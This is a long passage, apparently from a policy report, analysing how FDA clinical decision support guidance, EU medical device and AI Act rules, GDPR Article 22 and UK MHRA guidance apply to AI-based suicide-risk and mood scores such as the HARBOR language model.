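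Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The software it excluded includes non-device decision support, which advises clinicians and meets four criteria. Software that fails any of them remains a device, whatever its maker calls it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but a developer who ignores it risks a dispute with the FDA, which enforces the law.

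### The four criteria

To count as non-device decision support, software must:

- not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from systems that measure the body
- work with medical information
- support or make recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition
- let that professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software

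Whether a series of measurements counts as a pattern depends largely on how close together they are taken. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Vital signs from separate appointments are generally not a pattern. The agency accepts that these cases lie on a continuum and relies on examples. Software can use the average daily step count of a patient with lung disease to suggest follow-up options and remain exempt, but software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings is a device.

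Medical information is the kind of information clinicians use to care for a patient, such as symptoms, diagnoses and test results. The FDA's 2022 guidance limited the term to information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. The 2026 version also includes less familiar information if "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed research, support its relevance.

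A recommendation must leave the clinician with a choice. It can be a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not a specific diagnosis or an instruction to give a particular treatment. It must also go to someone licensed, registered or certified to provide healthcare, such as a nurse, psychologist or clinical social worker, and not to a patient, relative or unlicensed volunteer.

To support independent review by clinicians, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language whom the software is for, what data it needs, how it works, and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and flag missing data. If a decision is urgent, the FDA considers the independent-review criterion unmet because the clinician is unlikely to have time for this review. The agency is concerned about automation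 bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that ranks authorised depression treatments by comparing a patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies. The clinician knows which facts the tool uses and, because the decision is not urgent, has time to assess the studies. The tool is still a device because it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show considerations such as drug warnings. A similar tool for chemotherapy is exempt because it does all three.

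None of the four exemption criteria sets a minimum level of accuracy, so a developer could openly report mediocre results and still qualify. The US health secretary can bring exempt software back under the device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only by issuing a formal order after a comment period.

### From regulated risk scores to enforcement discretion

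In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software producing a risk score for a specific condition was a device, because the score was a specific output and not a recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency has deleted this statement. The FDA has announced enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against certain products that those rules legally cover, but it has not said that a single score is a recommendation. The discretion applies to a tool with a single output if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other three criteria.

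Two of the FDA's examples are risk scores. One predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The other estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The cardiovascular score would remain under active oversight if it predicted events in the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic variants with no established relevance.

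According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, software that gives a single recommendation can now count as non-device decision support. Gonzalez and Newberger and the law firm Covington read the guidance differently. They say the FDA has kept its interpretation of the law but chosen not to enforce it, and FDA staff later confirmed this reading. The difference matters to developers because the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion without a change in the law, and they would then be selling an unauthorised device.

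Covington also notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate" or say when a decision is time-critical. The agency revised the guidance without a formal comment period, so developers and patient groups had no chance to ask for definitions first.

### The agency's answers in March 2026

FDA staff answered some of these questions at an online town hall on 11 March. The transcript, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), includes several answers directly relevant to mood and risk scores.

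One question to the FDA concerned software that analyses a short voice recording and makes recommendations about mental health conditions that were validated in a peer-reviewed study. The FDA replied that, despite that validation, the software would probably not be exempt, because it analyses a signal or pattern rather than medical information.

When asked about a tool that outputs a single risk score, the FDA said it would apply enforcement discretion if a single score is clinically appropriate and the tool meets all the other criteria. It gave no test for when a single score is clinically appropriate.

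In deciding whether an alert is a device, the FDA looks at whether the clinician has enough time to consider the reasons for the recommendation. According to the FDA, the cardiovascular example is a device because the clinician would have to act too quickly to review the prediction, but "not all" software that warns of harm within 24 hours is a device for that reason. A developer therefore has to consider how the clinician will use a prediction as well as the period it covers.

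The FDA also said that software built on a large language model can qualify if it gives clinicians enough information to review its recommendations.

### Four designs compared

The table classifies four kinds of score using the FDA's published reasoning. These classifications are analysis, not FDA rulings, and a developer can ask the agency about a particular product.

| Design | No signals or patterns | Medical information | Recommendation to a clinician | Independent review | Likely status |
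|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day suicide-attempt score from records | Meets | Meets, if the inputs have accepted relevance | Fails, as a single score | Depends on urgency and explanation | Device, possibly under enforcement discretion |
| HARBOR-like score | Probably meets | Probably fails because of the photo count | Fails, as a single score | Fails as tested | Device under active oversight |
| Voice-based score | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails, if a single score | Depends on urgency and explanation | Device under active oversight |
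| Mood score shown to the patient | Depends on the inputs | Depends on the inputs | Fails, because no clinician receives it | Fails, for the same reason | Device, unless a wellness product or covered by another policy |

### A 30-day suicide-attempt score

A score that uses diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits analyses no signals, and most of its inputs have well-established relevance. Rough proxies, such as the Dutch team's measure of the therapeutic relationship, are harder to defend because few guidelines would support them. Because the score is a single output, its developer can hope for enforcement discretion at most.

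A 30-day prediction window falls between the 24 hours that the FDA rejected for cardiovascular events and the 90 days that it accepted for transplant patients. How a hospital uses the score probably matters more. A monthly list like REACH VET's gives clinicians time to read the record and decide whether the score makes sense, but an alert that appears as an emergency doctor is about to discharge a patient may not.

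Even the monthly list may not qualify for the exemption. The FDA's examples of devices include software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from readings such as daily heart rate. The FDA states no time limit for that prediction but still treats the clinician's decision as time-critical. It could take the same view of decisions about patients predicted to attempt suicide within the next month.

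The clinician also needs to know what the score is based on, because being told only that a patient is in the top 5% for risk gives them nothing to check. A short list of the factors that raised the score, with dates and any missing data, would let the clinician notice, for example, that a "recent suicide attempt" was a coding error. Such a list is harder to produce with 650 variables, as in the new REACH VET model, but the FDA now advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader.

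### HARBOR's photos, locations and unexplained number

Siddhant intends HARBOR only for trained behavioural healthcare providers. If they all hold a licence or something similar, this helps meet part of one criterion, that recommendations go to a professional.

HARBOR probably passes the test on signals and patterns. Its blood results come from laboratories, and its step counts are monthly figures, which are coarser than the daily average in the FDA's lung-disease example. Siddhant also instructs the model to treat each month independently and not to assume that it is part of a series. The hourly or daily predictions that Siddhant proposes as future work would have more difficulty passing the test.

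PHQ-9 and GAD-7 totals, sleep and thyroid results clearly count as medical information, but some of the other inputs may not. Monthly spending could reasonably count, since psychiatrists recognise buying sprees as a symptom of mania. The case for location entropy is weaker, because clinicians have no accepted way to interpret a monthly value.

The photo count is HARBOR's weakest input. A person might take more photos because they are manic, on holiday or the parent of a new baby, and Siddhant offers no specific evidence that the number reflects mood. In the FDA's cardiovascular example, adding one kind of data without established relevance was enough to keep the whole function under active oversight. The photo count would probably have the same effect on HARBOR.

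Each number on HARBOR's scale stands for a clinical state, such as severe depression, so the score is a specific diagnostic output rather than a set of options. To benefit from enforcement discretion, MainCharacter.AI would have to argue that a single score is clinically appropriate. This argument is weak for patients in a mixed state, which the scale cannot represent.

The other problem is that Siddhant told the model to return one whole number "with no explanation, no extra text". A clinician who sees only "−2" cannot tell whether it reflects a high PHQ-9 total, a month of poor sleep or fewer photos. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more a product is a "black box" to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device.

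Siddhant also says that HARBOR gives clinicians a confidence estimate and can abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The published instructions allow neither, because they require exactly one number every time. In a separate test, Siddhant asked for a confidence estimate alongside the score, and HARBOR's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. Even a well-calibrated estimate would not show the clinician why the model was confident or uncertain.

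MainCharacter.AI could fix much of this by dropping the photo count and location, displaying the remaining inputs, explaining which mattered most, and disclosing that the patient data came from three people. If the FDA then accepted a single mood score as clinically appropriate, a model tested on three patients could reach clinics without outside review. A careful clinician who read the disclosure would probably not use the model, but the four criteria would not prevent a less careful one from doing so.

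### Voices and written messages

The FDA's March answer largely settles the status of a voice-based score. A system that checks recordings like PRIORI's for the speech patterns of mania is analysing a signal, so it is not eligible for enforcement discretion.

The result could be different if the software used a clinician's note of "rapid speech" instead of analysing the audio. The FDA draws the same distinction between software that analyses a scan and software that summarises a radiologist's written findings. Software that reads patients' messages, as Talkspace's does, also has no audio to analyse, but its alerts about suicide risk would still raise the question of urgency.

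### Mood scores as wellness products

A mood score shown to a patient fails the recommendation criterion even if an equally accurate clinician's version of the same software would qualify. Covington notes that earlier drafts of the guidance proposed enforcement discretion for some patient-facing tools, but the final versions left it out. The maker's main alternative is the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) policy, which the agency also revised on 6 January.

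The FDA's general wellness policy covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy life, including those that help people manage stress or sleep. According to a summary in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the law excludes healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a medical device if it is unrelated to disease. If the software links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic condition, the FDA only exercises enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples include an app that records sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". An app that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy.

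The 2026 revision is much more permissive for wearables. Products with non-invasive sensors can now estimate measures such as blood pressure and heart-rate variability and relate them to stress or recovery, as long as the maker intends them only for wellness. Values that look like clinical ones need validation. Gonzalez and Newberger call this a "pendulum swing" from the FDA's earlier warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP, in which the agency treated a blood pressure estimate as inherently medical.

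A product falls outside the policy if it names a disease, uses a diagnostic threshold, or claims to screen for or monitor a condition. An app could therefore tell a user that she slept less and moved more than usual this week, but it could not show her HARBOR's scale, which names depression and mania, or tell her that her PHQ-9 total had passed the cut-off for moderate depression.

The app may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it must not name a condition, call the reading abnormal or provide ongoing alerts for managing a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. If a woman with bipolar disorder sleeps very little for three nights, she may need to phone her psychiatrist quickly, but the app could not tell her why. Makers can avoid device regulation by making a warning vaguer, but this may also make it less useful. The FDA notes that a product's status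 under the policy does not show that it is safe or effective.

### What device status brings

The maker of a regulated device usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of moderate-risk device go through a separate De Novo review, and the highest-risk devices need full approval with stronger clinical evidence. Reviewers outside the company can ask whether the developer tested the score on new patients, but they do not always require a trial showing that patients do better.

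After a device is on sale, its maker must also go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a developer keeps retraining its software, the FDA can approve a change control plan in advance, which states what the developer may change and how it will test each new version. The developer of an exempt score can retrain it without this review, and clinicians may not know that the previous version would have given the same patient a different score.

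Device makers must also register with the FDA, run a quality management system and report incidents. They generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals must also report such deaths. Few people would know how to apply these reporting rules to a suicide-risk score, because even a good model gives low scores to some patients who later die. A single missed case may not be a malfunction, but several at one hospital could reveal that a software update had broken the link to its pharmacy records. Without a reporting duty, each hospital may see only its own cases.

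A tool under enforcement discretion is legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce these duties against it.

### Federal rules on transparency and discrimination

A federal rule on certified electronic record systems, which most US hospitals use, covers predictive tools supplied as part of those systems, whether or not the tools are regulated as medical devices. Since the start of 2025, a company that supplies such a tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its purpose, inputs, training data and performance, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how often it will be updated.

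This information helps a hospital decide whether to switch on a suicide-risk score, but the rule has large gaps. A vendor can state that no external validation is available. If the hospital or another company built the score, the record-system vendor must provide a place for the information, but nobody has to fill it in. A version of HARBOR that clinicians used through a separate website would fall outside the rule.

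In December 2025, HHS proposed removing these requirements, often called "model cards", as part of a wider cut to its rules on record systems. The FDA's recommendations on independent review would still give developers of exempt tools a reason to disclose how their software works. However, the FDA does not routinely check disclosures for products it does not review.

The non-discrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act puts duties on hospitals and clinics that receive federal health funding, rather than on the makers of the scores they use. Since May 2025, these providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duties apply to paper checklists as well as language models.

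Many suicide-risk models use age and sex, so the rule clearly applies to them. HARBOR uses neither, but serious depression can be a disability, and a PHQ-9 total arguably measures it. The rule does not ban such inputs, which a mood score could hardly work without, but a clinic would have to consider whether, for example, high scores lead staff to turn patients away or restrict their treatment without good reason. Small clinics may struggle to do this if the developer tells them little about the model, which is another reason the proposed cut to the transparency rule matters.

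### State laws on AI in mental healthcare

Some states directly regulate how clinicians use AI. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. It forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients in therapy, "detect emotions or mental states", or produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

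A therapist in Illinois who used HARBOR to score a client's mood would appear to break the ban on detecting mental states, even if the therapist reviewed every score. The Act does let therapists track progress by using AI to analyse anonymised data, but a score in a named client's file is hard to describe as anonymised. Because the Act does not cover physicians, a psychiatrist could use the same software.

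Nevada bars mental health professionals from using AI to provide care directly to patients, but lets them use it for administrative work. Texas lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the results and tell patients about it. Even if the FDA does not regulate a score sold nationwide, a state may therefore forbid some customers to use it. Consumer privacy law can also apply when the score comes from an app.

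### Malpractice and product liability

A family that sues a clinician for malpractice after a suicide must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care a reasonable professional would have met, and that this contributed to the death. A risk score could be evidence for either side. The family might ask why a psychiatrist ignored a high score, or why an emergency doctor trusted a low one when the patient had described a plan.

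Labelling a score "decision support" tends to shift responsibility towards the clinician, because the maker can say it left the decision to a professional. This is fair only if the professional could judge the score. HARBOR does not explain its score, so the clinician would carry most of the blame for a recommendation they could not check.

Families may also sue the developer, although US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product in such cases. Full FDA approval blocks many state-law claims, but the more common clearance, based on similarity to an existing device, generally does not. Exempt tools have no such protection. Liability gives their developers a reason to be careful, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a family may never learn that a score contributed to the decision.

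### The case for and against lighter oversight

The strongest practical argument for the 2026 policy is that the old one seemed to require developers to provide a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate, as Covington explains. Risk scores are also not new in medicine. A clinician can add up a PHQ-9 on paper without involving the FDA, and a simple model that combines the total with a history of past suicide attempts may be no more dangerous. If each update to the model required months of review, hospitals might keep using an older, less accurate version.

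Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner when it issued the guidance, argued that the agency should promote these products and "guard against major safety concerns" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). *Protecting Trust, Enabling Care* (2026), an opinion piece in Behavioral Health News from the practice-software company SimplePractice, makes a similar case. It accepts that loose rules can harm patients but warns that broad ones can keep useful tools from clinicians. Cooley criticises the FDA for still supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by an aeronautics institute. This is a fair criticism of the guidance, though later research has examined the problem in medicine.

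Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation before patient safety. They accept that it used to be too strict with low-risk software, but warn that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The four criteria for exempting decision support do little to prevent this, because they cover a program's inputs, users and explanations but not its validation. A score based on records may therefore escape review despite poor evidence, even though a voice score with good evidence counts as a device.

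The lighter regime also depends heavily on clinicians to review the scores they use. A psychiatrist with 15 minutes per patient is unlikely to study a validation report, and a small clinic has no statistician to study it for them. If many clinicians use the same flawed score, independent review by each of them gives much less protection than one competent review before sale.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about a different approach to regulating generative AI, software that produces text and other content (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the paper changes no policy but proposes judging a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A suicide-risk score would rank low on independence, because a clinician makes the decision, but high on harm.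 Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that patient-facing products may need stronger controls, since patients are less able to spot errors.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed this structure in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warned that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also asked the FDA not to extend the word "device" to software that the law excludes. The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency has little experience to draw on, because no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, as MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out. HARBOR is a language model, so a regulated version would be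 among the first such devices.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) highlights a possible trade in the FDA's paper, in which the agency might accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would be reasonable for suicide-risk scores that give clinicians time to think. A developer could skip premarket review if it registered the score, published its accuracy in patients whose data had not been used to train it, and reported failures. Under current policy, a developer whose score benefits from enforcement discretion can skip the review without doing any of these things.

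## How the European Union and the United Kingdom classify scores

European law has no counterpart to the US category of non-device decision support. In the EU, software that processes a patient's data for a medical purpose is generally a medical device, even if a clinician makes every decision. The United Kingdom applies much the same rule but often allows lighter checks.

### The Snitem ruling

France used to require national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France challenged the requirement, which led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017). Unusually, the companies wanted their software to count as a medical device. A device that meets EU requirements carries a CE mark and can be sold throughout the EU, so France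 could not demand a second certificate.

Philips's software compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor planned to prescribe. It warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses, but the doctor still chose the prescription. The Court held that software with this function is a medical device even if it does not act directly on the body, as Soulier Avocats' *What type of software is to be considered as a medical device* reports.

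Software is a medical device only if its maker specifically intends it for a medical purpose. Lexgo's *Court of Justice finds prescription support software to be a medical device* notes that general-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it. Software that only stores or transmits records is not a device either. A hospital's record system is therefore not usually a device, but a module that calculates suicide risk from those records is.

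Snitem concerned an older directive. The Medical Device Regulation, which replaced it in 2021, covers risk scores more explicitly because its list of medical purposes includes the "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease. Clinicians in psychiatric services would use a suicide-risk score to manage patients' illnesses, so a developer selling to those services would have a weak argument that the score falls outside the list because a suicide attempt is an event and not a disease.

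### Rule 11, step by step

A device's class determines who checks it before sale. Makers of most class I devices assess their own products. For devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, a notified body must also assess the maker's evidence, most closely for class III. Notified bodies are independent organisations approved by national authorities.

Rule 11 of the Regulation sets the class of most medical software:

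1. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa.
2. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
3. It moves up to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.

Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

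The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also advises developers on the EU rules, because they apply in Northern Ireland. According to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device will be at least class IIa under the Regulation.

Read literally, Rule 11 puts a suicide-risk score in class III, since a wrongly low score could lead a doctor to send home a patient who then dies. Official EU guidance takes a more flexible approach. Its current version dates from June 2025, as the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced. An illustrative table in the guidance combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output:

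| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Not serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

A high risk of suicide is a critical condition. If staff use the score to decide whom to assess first, it drives clinical management and most likely falls in class IIb. A developer might argue for class IIa because the score only informs clinicians, while a cautious notified body could cite the wording of Rule 11 to insist on class III. The "decision support" label may therefore lower the class, but the score still needs outside assessment.

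The class of a mood tracker depends on what it does. A diary that stores entries and shows them unchanged is not a medical device. In the guidance's example, software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is in class IIb, because depression is a serious condition and the output is diagnostic. HARBOR would probably be in class IIb for the same reason, since its scale includes severe depression and severe mania. Software that adjusts a patient's therapy in response to its own diagnosis can be in class III under a separate rule.

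The EU makes an exception for hospitals that build their own software. A health institution can make and use a device without involving a notified body if the device meets basic safety requirements and the institution has a suitable quality system, does not transfer the device to another organisation, and can show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. GGzE, the Dutch institution that developed its own suicide-risk score, might be able to use this exception, but would lose it by supplying the score to other hospitals.

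In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broad reform of medical device law. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal's aims as reducing burdens and making the rules more predictable while keeping a high level of health protection. The proposal would also put some software in lower classes. A suicide-risk score is a poor candidate for a lower class because errors can be fatal. The current Rule 11 applies until the EU adopts a change.

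### From device class to high-risk AI

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the International Bar Association's *AI-based medical devices*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside "notified body". A score that Rule 11 places in class IIa or above is therefore also a high-risk AI system. A hospital's in-house score that needs no notified body appears not to be high-risk under this test.

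High-risk status adds several duties to those in device law:

- **Data governance.** Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. The developer must look for biases and gaps, such as the suicide incidents missing from the Dutch team's counts. PEARL's three patients could not meet this standard for psychiatric patients in general.
- **Human oversight.** Clinicians must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. HARBOR, which returns a single number without an explanation, would need redesigning.
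- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events that help people trace problems. Hospitals must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

A family may ask questions about a suicide long after six months have passed, so a hospital should keep a record of the score, the software version and the information the clinician saw for as long as it keeps the patient's other clinical records.

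Developers often need data on characteristics such as ethnicity to check for bias. Under the 2026 amendments, they may use such sensitive data if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

The amendments also weakened a duty on developers and hospitals, which previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to support staff in learning about it, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Hospitals using high-risk systems must still assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

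### The 2026 amendments and the new dates

Medical device companies tried to exempt their products from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission's December proposal would have done this by moving device law to another part of the Act's annex. Parliament voted for the same move in March 2026, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. Negotiators rejected it in May, and the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved only machinery law. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the question is settled.

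MedTech Europe, an industry group, had wanted AI requirements to apply through device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Its concern about duplication is reasonable, since the AI Act and device law both require risk management and a quality system. The final law partly addresses this concern by requiring the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act requirements can be limited because device law already gives equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall.

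The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, but most duties for high-risk systems now start later:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them | 2 August 2026 |
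| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Some suicide-risk scores may fall under both of the last two rows. Annex III also lists systems that triage emergency patients, which could include a score used to decide which emergency department patients see a psychiatrist first. The developer of such a score should plan for the earlier of the two dates.

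Scores already on the market get a generous grace period. A developer that lawfully sells one copy before the relevant date can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The grace period gives developers a reason to leave an old suicide-risk model unchanged even when better data become available.

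There may also be too few organisations ready to carry out the assessments. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, warns in *Council and Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that a one-year delay does not make up for almost two years in which legislators did little to enable these bodies' approval under the AI Act. The final law lets existing device assessors examine high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months, until January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin.

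### Emotion recognition and its medical exception

Under the AI Act, an emotion recognition system infers a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as data about their face, voice or way of moving. A system that infers sadness from speech would meet the definition, but one that uses PHQ-9 answers or the words in a written message would not, because those are not biometric data. HARBOR's monthly totals of steps and spending are also unlikely to count as biometric data.

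It is less clear whether detecting mania or depression counts as recognising an emotion. Both are illnesses that can last for months, and the Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions. But a system that detects depression partly by recognising sadness in a patient's voice would be hard to distinguish from an emotion recognition system. DepressionAgent, which uses speech, facial expression and posture, raises this problem.

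The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the medical exception to therapeutic uses, such as the use of a certified medical device, and exclude general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. Under the guidelines, a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education is prohibited.

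The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace is sensible because an employee may agree to voice monitoring out of fear of the consequences of refusing, and an employer could use signs of depression against them. The ban does not cover a psychiatric clinic using the same software for its patients. The clinic must tell patients about any emotion recognition, and the duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

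### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This could apply to decision support even if a clinician always makes the final decision.

The Court of Justice made that assumption much less safe in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay debts, and a bank then refused her a loan. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it worked, but would not disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

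The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to the bank, and the bank would often be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

The case concerned contracts and credit. The Court did not consider clinical scores, but its reasoning could apply to them. If a hospital uses a vendor's software on its own behalf, the hospital would usually be responsible for both the score and the decision. A company that scores its own app users and sends the results to clinics might have to comply with Article 22 itself.

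### Does a clinician's review take the score outside Article 22?

A clinician's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it has a real influence on the outcome. Under European regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so just clicking "approve" is not enough.

If an emergency doctor interviews a patient, reads the record and forms a view of the risk before looking at the score, the doctor's decision would normally fall outside Article 22. The decision could fall within it if the doctor has two minutes, sees "low risk" and discharges the patient without asking about suicide. A decision about access to healthcare can be significant enough for Article 22, and this discharge could lead to the patient's death.

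To tell whether clinicians think about a score before accepting it, hospitals can look at what they read, how long they spent and whether they recorded their own reasons. Counting how often clinicians disagree with the software is less informative and cannot settle the question. If they follow it in 98% of cases, they may be approving its output without thinking, or the score may be good.

Reviewing only flagged patients, however carefully, also leaves everyone else unreviewed. At one of the US pilot sites that Yarborough and colleagues studied, case managers phoned the 2.5% of patients with the highest scores, and nobody reviewed the other 97.5%. This may not matter legally if those patients keep their usual care and the call is extra. But if the score controls access to a scarce crisis service, a patient just below the cut-off may have been refused it by software alone.

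A phone call offering support is unlikely to have a significant effect in itself. A decision to detain someone clearly does, but mental health laws normally require a professional to make that decision after an assessment. The risk is that a high score influences the assessment so strongly that the professional only confirms the score.

If Article 22 applies, a hospital cannot rely on its usual legal ground for using records in treatment. A solely automated decision based on health data needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is a poor legal basis for a patient in crisis, who may lack capacity or feel unable to refuse. For most hospitals, the practical answer is to give clinicians the time and information to reach their own decisions.

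The Digital Omnibus, the pending package of GDPR amendments, would also reword Article 22. The proposed change mainly concerns decisions needed for a contract, so it would affect lenders more than psychiatric hospitals.

### Explaining and contesting a score

When Article 22 applies, the patient can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain how it actually used the person's data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the outcome could help. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right.

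A developer could explain a suicide-risk score in the same way. Suppose a logistic regression model gives a patient a 3% risk of an attempt within 30 days, and a recent attempt in the patient's record triples the odds. Without that entry, the odds would fall from about 0.031 to 0.010, and the risk to about 1%. If the entry was a coding error, the patient would know to challenge it. This would be harder with a language model like HARBOR, because if the developer asked it to explain a score, its explanation might not reflect how it produced the score.

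When an automated decision is based on explicit consent, the patient must also be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards. Review helps only if it happens in time, so a patient being sent home from an emergency department needs to speak to a clinician before leaving.

Even when a clinician's review takes the decision outside Article 22, patients can ask for a copy of their data, have factual errors corrected and, in some cases, object to the scoring. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a significant decision, even one made by a person, but only for systems listed in Annex III. Once the high-risk rules apply, a patient scored by an emergency triage tool could use this right, while a patient scored on a psychiatric ward might not be able to.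 This gap is hard to justify because both patients have the same reason to want an explanation.

### How the United Kingdom decides what is a device

Great Britain still uses device rules based on the EU's older directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU Regulation. The MHRA guidance, last updated in July 2026, applies two tests to mental health software: whether it has a medical purpose, and whether it does enough with the data.

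A medical purpose includes assessing risk, predicting a crisis and monitoring symptoms at a level that a clinician would consider relevant. Calling an app a wellbeing product does not remove its medical purpose. The MHRA may infer a medical purpose if the app includes the PHQ-9 and lets people with any score continue to use it, or if the NHS recommends the app. This approach is stricter than the US policy on wellness products.

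The second test separates simple functions from complex ones. The examples in the guidance show where the MHRA draws the line:

| Function | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Adds up PHQ-9 answers and shows the working | Not a device |
| Plots PHQ-9 totals on a graph | Not a device |
| Flags PHQ-9 totals that are unusually far above the average | Device |
| Uses patient records to rate who needs review first | Device |
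| Sounds an alarm when phone use suggests a possible relapse | Device |

Software that calculates a PHQ-9 score avoids classification as a medical device only if users can easily check the calculation. The maker must explain how the questionnaire works and its limits, and have evidence from user studies that a typical user can spot a wrong total without a calculator. This exception applies in Great Britain but not to products seeking an EU CE mark.

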